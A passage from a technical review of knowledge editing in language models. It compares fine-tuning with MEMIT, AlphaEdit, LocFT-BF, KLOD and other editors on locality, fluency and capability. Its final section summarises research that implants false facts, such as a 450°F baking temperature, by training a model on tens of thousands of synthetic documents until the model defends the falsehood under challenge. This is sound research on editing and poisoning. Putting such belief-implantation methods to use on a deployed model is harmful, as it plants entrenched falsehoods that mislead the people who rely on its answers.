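If the random facts accounted for most of the editor's performance, they might improve MEMIT as well, and the tie on CounterFact would be weak evidence for the merits of fine-tuning itself. Gangadhar and Stratos ran one test of this kind, on a method that was already very good at locality. That method, from Li, Li and colleagues' *SWEA* (2024), leaves the model's weights unchanged. It learns a vector to add to the subject's input embeddings (the vectors that represent its tokens before the first layer) and stores it under the subject's exact sequence of tokens. The model applies the vector only when that sequence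 appears in a prompt.

Adding 10,661 random facts to this editor's training data changed locality from 79.0 to 79.4 and left the edit score at 91.2. Gangadhar and Stratos concluded that such data is unnecessary when the editor is given the subject. This is convincing for SWEA, because a prompt about a different subject normally reaches an unchanged model, so there is little locality to protect. But the conclusion does not extend to MEMIT, which is also given the subject but changes weights that all prompts share.

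Baghel, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving UnderEdit & OverEdit with Iterative & Neighbor-Assisted Model Editing*, tested MEMIT directly, citing the 2024 fine-tuning result as their inspiration. MEMIT searches for a hidden state that produces the new object, and they added a term to this search that rewards the model for still answering one neighboring prompt with the old object. For instance, if the edit changes the maker of the iPad from Apple to Honda, the neighboring prompt might be about the iPhone 11, whose maker should remain Apple.

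On 960 CounterFact edits to GPT-J, the added neighbor raised locality from 83 to 95 and lowered generalization from 97 to 92, so the edit score rose from 93 to 95. On GPT-2 XL, the score rose from 82 to 86. But with PMET, a close relative of MEMIT, the added neighbor made Llama-2 collapse, and the score fell from 93 to 76. The neighbors came from the benchmark's own list for each edit, with one used for editing and the others for testing, so they matched the test even more closely than the random facts in the fine-tuning experiments did.

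The kind of data also matters. In *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024) studied a fault that CounterFact's locality prompts cannot detect, because those prompts are always about other subjects. After an edit naming Steve Jobs as the founder of Microsoft, a model may answer "Steve Jobs" to almost any question about Microsoft. On questions about other properties of edited subjects, GPT-J gave the new object an average probability of 0.63% before editing and 33.45% after editing with MEMIT.

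Zhang and colleagues then found that adding facts about the same subject, such as the location of Microsoft's headquarters, to MEMIT's search improved its results on all four of their tests for this kind of overfitting. Adding paraphrases of the edited fact made everything worse except performance on paraphrased prompts. They suggested that paraphrases strengthen the link between the subject and the new object regardless of what the question asks. The 2024 fine-tuning editor used pseudo-paraphrases and, in mass editing, random facts, so its training data did little to prevent this overfitting.

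Added data therefore helps specialized editors too, at least on CounterFact. Fine-tuning had more to gain from it because MEMIT's covariance matrix already provides a good deal of protection. No one has yet compared the two methods using the same facts for the same 10,000 edits, so the tie on CounterFact shows only that fine-tuning with suitable data can match MEMIT run without such data, not that the two algorithms are equal.

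### Training only layers 3 to 5

Gangadhar and Stratos got the best CounterFact score for fine-tuning by training only layers 3 to 5 of GPT-J, which are among the layers that MEMIT edits. This raised the score from 86.5 to 91.1 and locality from 72.0 to 80.2, but made the method somewhat more dependent on the model.

This run also differed from the main one in not using LoRA. Dropping LoRA can itself improve results, as it did in GPT-2 XL with all layers trained, where the score rose from 85.4 to 86.9. Wang and colleagues' result on GPT-J provides the missing control. They trained every layer without LoRA and scored 86.6, almost the same as the LoRA result. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from restricting the layers, though the two teams' training setups differed slightly.

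It is less clear that the benefit comes from these particular layers, since training any three layers might limit the damage to unrelated facts. Gangadhar and Stratos trained only one other layer by itself, layer 21, and there they used naive fine-tuning without the masked loss or the added data. Wang and colleagues found a similar but smaller benefit from restricting the layers in their own editor, which scored 89.8 on CounterFact with layers 3 to 8 and 87.7 with all layers. On ZsRE the two versions tied at 63.6, and on WikiRecent training all layers was very slightly better. They suspected that layers 3 to 8 suit CounterFact because Meng and colleagues had used that dataset to find them. None of this conflicts with the finding of Hase and colleagues, which concerned the traces of individual facts.

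### Damaged text and two repairs

The editor's main weakness is in free-form text generation. Fluency, the measure of variety in word sequences that the MEMIT paper also used, fell from 622.4 in the original GPT-J to 352.0. Consistency, which measures how similar the model's text about an edited subject is to reference texts about subjects that really have the new property, fell from 29.4 to 5.2. MEMIT raised consistency to 40.1 and kept fluency at 619.9. In single editing, fine-tuning also had lower consistency than ROME, at 15.2 compared with 41.9.

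Naive fine-tuning did not cause this damage, scoring 626.1 on fluency and 31.0 on consistency. Consistency fell to 6.1 when Gangadhar and Stratos masked the prompt. A plausible explanation from Wang and colleagues is that a loss on only a few target tokens makes the model overfit to producing them and lose its general ability to write. In one of their examples, the edit moved the Inner Circle railway line from Melbourne to Singapore. The fine-tuned model then wrote that the line's surroundings include "Melbourne Melbourne Melbourne", which is repetitive and keeps the old answer.

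Gangadhar and Stratos proposed a simple repair, training on ordinary text at the same time:

L_total = (1 − γ)L + γL_wiki, with γ = 0.1

Here L_wiki is the usual loss over every token of random Wikipedia articles. Fluency recovered to 609.2 and consistency to 29.2, but the edit score fell to 84.8, a point below MEMIT's.

SAUL, the editor that Wang and colleagues introduced in October 2024, puts the repair into the edit sentences themselves. It joins a random fact a to the end of each edited sentence and minimizes

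L_SAUL(θ) = − Σ log p_θ(o, a | π)

In the Darrieux example, the prompt stays masked, but the model is trained to produce "English" followed by a whole unrelated sentence, such as the one about Crate & Barrel. The random fact protects other knowledge as before, and because all of its tokens count toward the loss, the model is also trained on complete sentences. Wang and colleagues joined 20 different facts to each CounterFact edit. They left out the pseudo-paraphrases, whose odd openings ("Q: How can I use a.") harmed the model's writing. Adding them back lowered SAUL's fluency score from 600.7 to 447.6.

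With all of GPT-J's layers trained, SAUL reached an edit score of 87.7 on CounterFact, slightly above both MEMIT and the 2024 editor. On the other datasets it scored slightly lower than the 2024 editor in the same setup, with 63.6 against 64.2 on ZsRE and 69.7 against 70.1 on WikiRecent. SAUL therefore mainly improves fluency, though on WikiRecent fluency still fell from 600.8 to 560.6. Wang and colleagues did not compare SAUL with the Wikipedia loss, which had restored fluency on CounterFact about as well.

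Both repairs returned consistency to roughly the unedited model's score of 29.4, reaching 29.2 with the Wikipedia loss and 31.0 with SAUL. By this measure, the repaired models wrote normally again, but their text reflected the new facts hardly more than that of the unedited model, which had not been trained on them. MEMIT scored clearly higher, at 40.1. Neither team tested whether the edited models could still do other tasks, such as answering exam questions or solving arithmetic problems.

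## Stronger fine-tuning and harder tests (2025 to 2026)

By 2025, many editors scored above 90% for efficacy on the standard benchmarks, but those scores were a poor guide to how an edited model would answer a user's question. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested six editors on Llama 2 under ordinary question-answering conditions and found an average success rate of 38.5%, compared with about 96% in the usual tests. Fine-tuning did about as well as ROME under these conditions. In 2026, a stronger version of fine-tuning succeeded on far more edits than the specialized editors, but later measurements showed that it also changed many answers it should have left alone.

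### Editing under realistic conditions

Yang and colleagues built QAEdit, a benchmark of 19,249 questions from three established question-answering datasets, and edited each model only on questions it had answered wrongly. They also tested the edited models differently. The usual test prompts the model with only the question used in the edit. It uses teacher forcing, which means feeding the model the correct earlier tokens of the answer, so an early mistake cannot affect later tokens. It also cuts the output off at the length of the correct answer and gives credit for each matching token. In their realistic test, the prompt includes instructions, the model writes until it stops on its own, and another language model judges the whole answer.

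The fall in scores is often put down to teacher forcing, but a controlled experiment with 3,000 QAEdit questions on Llama 3 shows that the other changes matter too. Each row adds one change to the row above it:

| Test condition | Masked fine-tuning | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual test | 100.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 |
| + instructions in the prompt | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 |
| + no teacher forcing | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 |
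| + a language model as judge | 75.1 | 78.3 | 70.4 |
| + the model decides when to stop | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 |

The last change lowered scores the most. Edited models often gave the right answer and then kept generating text, either repeating the answer several times (for example, "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen") or adding something false.

Masked fine-tuning here means training one MLP layer with prompt masking, without the added data that Gangadhar and Stratos used. On the full set of QAEdit questions, it scored higher than ROME on Llama 2 (61.1% against 58.5%), about the same on Mistral-7B (56.2% against 55.5%) and much lower on Llama 3 (56.0% against 69.1%). Neither method is clearly better for single edits.

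The gap was much wider in sequential editing, where one model receives edits one after another. After 1,000 edits, models edited with masked fine-tuning still answered 40.5% of the edited questions correctly on average, while the other methods averaged less than 3%, with ROME and MEMIT close to zero. But the fine-tuned models had lost most of their other knowledge, with locality at 20.4% on Mistral-7B, 7.2% on Llama 2 and 0.4% on Llama 3.

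### Cycling through all the edits

Yang and four of the same co-authors then looked for the cause of these failures in how researchers had been running fine-tuning. In *Fine-Tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (2026), they point out that the usual editing code trains on one edit until the model has learned it, then moves on to the next and never returns. They call this depth-first training. Ordinary fine-tuning is breadth-first and goes through the whole dataset several times.

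They compared depth-first and breadth-first training on 1,000 ZsRE edits to Llama 3, keeping everything else the same. Breadth-first training raised the efficacy of masked fine-tuning from 75.3% to 99.7% and its generalization from 67.2% to 91.8%. On Mistral-7B, efficacy rose from 41.1% to 100%. To see why, they divided the edits into five groups. At the end of depth-first training, the model gave the new answer for 96% of the last group but only 51% of the first, because later edits had overwritten earlier ones. After five breadth-first passes, it did so for at least 97% of every group.

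Changing the order raised capability from 28.3 to 39.3, still well below the original 57.3. Capability here is the edited model's average result on general tests such as MMLU (exam questions) and GSM8K (school mathematics). The team attributed the remaining damage to updating the weights after every edit, which makes the updates erratic. Larger batches restored much of the capability but slightly reduced generalization. In the earlier QAEdit tests, larger batches had made masked fine-tuning worse, but there, training on each batch still finished before the next began.

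Even with breadth-first training, fine-tuning that computes the loss only on the last token of the answer stayed at 0% efficacy on Llama 3. This helps explain why some earlier papers reported such poor fine-tuning baselines.

### 160 places to fine-tune

The team next asked which weights to train. In each of Llama 3's 32 layers, they tried training the whole layer, the attention component, the MLP, and each of two matrices within the MLP. They tested each of these 160 locations with 1,000 ZsRE edits.

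Almost every location gave near-perfect efficacy, as expected from Hase and colleagues' results for ROME, but location affected the other measures. Generalization was highest when the team trained early layers, around 3 to 8, with a smaller peak around layers 20 to 25. Capability held up best when the team trained later layers, and when it trained a single matrix instead of a whole component.

For the localization dispute, this means that a model can learn a new answer almost anywhere, but the location affects how well the answer carries over to rewordings and how much else changes. The early peak overlaps with the layers that locate-then-edit methods usually choose, so edits there may generalize better. However, the study did not include causal tracing, so it cannot show whether tracing would have found the best location.

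LocFT-BF combines breadth-first training in batches with a chosen location for the update. The location was chosen with priority to capability, on the reasoning that added training data could improve generalization later. It is the down-projection in layer 22 for Llama 3 and in layer 6 for Qwen2.5-7B.

### From 3,000 to 100,000 edits

The main specialized rival was AlphaEdit, a locate-then-edit method. It restricts each weight change to the null space of the keys for the knowledge being preserved, so multiplying the change by any of those keys gives zero and the layer's output for them stays the same. RLEdit, another rival, trains a hypernetwork with reinforcement learning.

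These were the results on Llama 3 after 3,000 edits, with the models writing their answers freely:

| Editor | ZsRE efficacy | ZsRE generalization | ZsRE capability | CounterFact efficacy | CounterFact generalization | CounterFact capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | – | 57.3 | – | – | 57.3 |
| MEMIT | 26.2 | 23.3 | 25.7 | 71.9 | 48.5 | 19.3 |
| AlphaEdit | 64.5 | 40.6 | 54.7 | 94.3 | 39.9 | 54.1 |
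| RLEdit | 66.7 | 59.4 | 57.4 | 65.3 | 33.2 | 55.5 |
| LocFT-BF | 99.0 | 75.8 | 57.0 | 99.7 | 33.2 | 57.1 |

LocFT-BF had the highest efficacy on all three models and all three datasets in the comparison, beating the next best editor by an average of 33.7 points. Its weak point was generalization on CounterFact, where MEMIT and AlphaEdit benefit from training with random prefixes. With five random prefixes per edit, LocFT-BF's generalization on Llama 3 rose from 33.2 to 50.9, above both MEMIT and AlphaEdit.

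In the largest run, LocFT-BF made 100,000 ZsRE edits to the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. Efficacy was 99.8% and generalization 57.6%, while capability fell only from 64.8 to 62.5. The team did not test any rival method at that size. The smaller Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models lost capability sharply beyond 20,000 edits when edited with RLEdit or UltraEdit, another recent editor.

Xiong, Tan and Chen (2025), in *Is Fine-Tuning an Effective Solution?*, had already found a similar result for edits given as long passages of text. Fine-tuning one down-projection outscored specialized editors on average, and its lead grew from 6.78 to 10.80 points as the number of edits per batch rose from 1 to 100, although its locality was not the best.

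### Is it fair to revisit the edits?

In the 3,000-edit comparison, LocFT-BF trains repeatedly on the whole set of edits, whereas AlphaEdit processes each batch once and then moves on. LocFT-BF is therefore a mass editor and does not handle edits as they arrive, although the comparison is described as lifelong editing. For new edits, LocFT-BF's developers propose adding each one to the accumulated set and fine-tuning again, or waiting until several have arrived.

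How much this matters depends on how often the model needs updating. At the reported 0.27 seconds per edit, LocFT-BF can train on 3,000 ZsRE edits in about 14 minutes. AlphaEdit can add one more edit in about 12 seconds, but it needs about ten hours for all 3,000, long enough for LocFT-BF to retrain on the full set 45 times. Revisiting past edits is reasonable for someone who can keep a list of them and update the model once a day. But a comparison that allows this is a poor test of which algorithm copes better when edits arrive one by one.

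The baselines also received less tuning. According to the paper's appendix, the team adjusted the batch size for each method and otherwise kept its official settings. They also added an end-of-answer token to every method's training targets, which addresses the runaway answers seen in the QAEdit tests. But they searched over locations in these particular models only for LocFT-BF, using one of the datasets in the comparison. AlphaEdit's efficacy on ZsRE was only 3.3% on Mistral-7B and 2.7% on Qwen2.5-7B, and better settings might have helped.

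### The missing locality test

The LocFT-BF paper measures general capability instead of locality, which it describes as a more direct and rigorous test of damage. But tests of general capability can miss damage close to the edit. A model may still solve mathematics problems while giving wrong answers about subjects similar to the edited ones.

Jeong, Kim and Kang (2026), in *KLOD*, ran the missing test in August 2026. They defined locality as the share of tokens for which the edited model's top prediction on unrelated prompts matches the original model's. This is stricter than CounterFact's original comparison of the old and new objects, so their figures are not comparable with the locality scores from 2022 and 2024. After 3,000 edits to Llama 3, they found:

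| Editor | CounterFact efficacy | CounterFact generalization | CounterFact locality | CounterFact capability | ZsRE locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 80.33 | 59.40 | 15.80 | 25.46 | 36.10 |
| LocFT-BF | 99.77 | 55.83 | 1.87 | 41.92 | 51.24 |
| KLOD | 99.70 | 47.37 | 44.75 | 60.77 | 86.47 |

On CounterFact, LocFT-BF changed nearly all the predictions it should have left alone. On ZsRE, where the locality questions are less closely related to the edits, it did better than AlphaEdit. Using LocFT-BF's official code, Jeong and colleagues also found that capability fell from 62.1 to 41.9 after CounterFact edits, whereas the method's developers had reported almost no loss. The two papers also report different capability scores for AlphaEdit after 3,000 CounterFact edits, 54.1 and 25.5. Jeong and colleagues ran AlphaEdit with a public library's default settings, so its locality score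 of 15.80 may not be its best.

KLOD keeps LocFT-BF's training procedure and location but replaces the loss:

L_KLOD = L_odds + 0.6 L_nt + 1.2 L_prefix

The ordinary loss keeps rewarding a higher probability for the new answer even when that probability is already close to one. L_odds drops to zero for each answer token once that token's probability reaches 0.85. To protect the other possible answers, L_nt removes the new answer's token from the model's predictions, rescales the rest to add up to one, and penalizes any difference from the original model. An edit that makes "Nintendo" the maker of TextEdit may raise the probability of "Nintendo", but it should preserve the ratio between the probabilities of "Apple" and "Microsoft". L_prefix penalizes changes in the model's predictions within the prompt.

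On CounterFact, most of the benefit came from L_nt. Removing L_nt lowered locality from 44.75 to 9.15, while removing L_prefix lowered it only to 41.30. The stopping threshold had little effect on its own.

KLOD's generalization on Llama 3 was about eight points below LocFT-BF's, but users can adjust the balance between generalization and locality by changing the threshold. Raising it from 0.85 to almost 1 gave a generalization of 62.35 and a locality of 19.48, both better than LocFT-BF's. On Qwen2.5-7B, KLOD improved both measures even at the default threshold. These scores rely on teacher forcing, though Jeong and colleagues report similar behavior when the models generate text freely.

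Even with a locality of 44.75, more than half of the predictions changed. Neither team tried adding the random facts that raised locality so much for Gangadhar and Stratos, so it is unclear whether they would make the new loss unnecessary or improve its results further.

### Older fine-tuning in newer papers

Some researchers still compare new editors with older forms of fine-tuning, as Park and Jo did in June 2026 for LLaDA, the masked diffusion model on which MEMIT had generalized better. After 500 CounterFact edits, constrained fine-tuning produced the new answer for 99% of the original prompts but only 28% of the reworded ones, compared with 91% and 56% for MEMIT. Park and Jo tried several constraint strengths and reported the best, so a poorly chosen strength does not explain the gap. However, the reworded prompts again favored MEMIT's use of random prefixes, and LocFT-BF's gain from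 similar prefixes suggests that fine-tuning could close some of the gap.

The choice of fine-tuning baseline can determine whether fine-tuning appears able to edit models at all. Jeong and colleagues included depth-first masked fine-tuning in their comparison, where its efficacy was 0.67% after 3,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3. LocFT-BF reached 99.77% on the same edits.

### Training on documents

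All of these tests measure whether a model repeats a short answer. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model uses an implanted fact in other tasks and defends it when challenged, which they call belief depth. One of their 24 false facts was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F.

For fine-tuning, Slocum and colleagues started from a several-paragraph description of a world in which the fact is true. A language model then wrote 40,000 documents set in that world, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers. They mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web documents and trained Llama 3.3 70B on the mixture with LoRA, usually one fact at a time. For AlphaEdit, they broke the same description into single-sentence edits.

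The fine-tuned models generally applied the new facts in tasks that did not mention them, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. Most of the beliefs also survived a warning that the model had just learned something false and a four-turn debate with another model that argued against them. AlphaEdit performed poorly on both kinds of test. It often implanted one aspect of a fact without the rest.

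Fine-tuning was less successful with blatantly false claims. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find errors in a text.

The comparison with AlphaEdit is somewhat lopsided. AlphaEdit works on short links between a subject and an object, and Slocum and colleagues had trouble fitting complicated claims into that form. Using more rewrites of each claim did not consistently help. Their method used about 20 million tokens of synthetic text per fact, which cost roughly $80 to generate, so it is impractical for making thousands of small corrections.

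It also reverses one of the main choices of the 2024 fine-tuning editor, which masked the prompt so that the loss covered only the new object. Slocum and colleagues computed the loss over whole documents, except for a short tag at the start. The tag and the web text made the model less likely to bring up the fact in unrelated conversations. When they used synthetic chats instead of documents, masking the user's messages weakened the implanted belief, while training on both sides of the conversation worked about as well as training on documents. A likely reason for the difference is that the prompt of a short edit contains nothing new, whereas the text around a fact in a document or chat often supports it.

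Variety in the documents mattered too. Slocum and colleagues kept the total at 40,000 documents and compared paraphrases of the original description with documents written from increasingly varied instructions. The paraphrases did about as well on direct questions, but much worse when the model had to apply the fact or work out its consequences. Gangadhar and Stratos's pseudo-paraphrases change only the words in front of the fact, so they vary even less and would probably not teach a model to use the fact in these ways.
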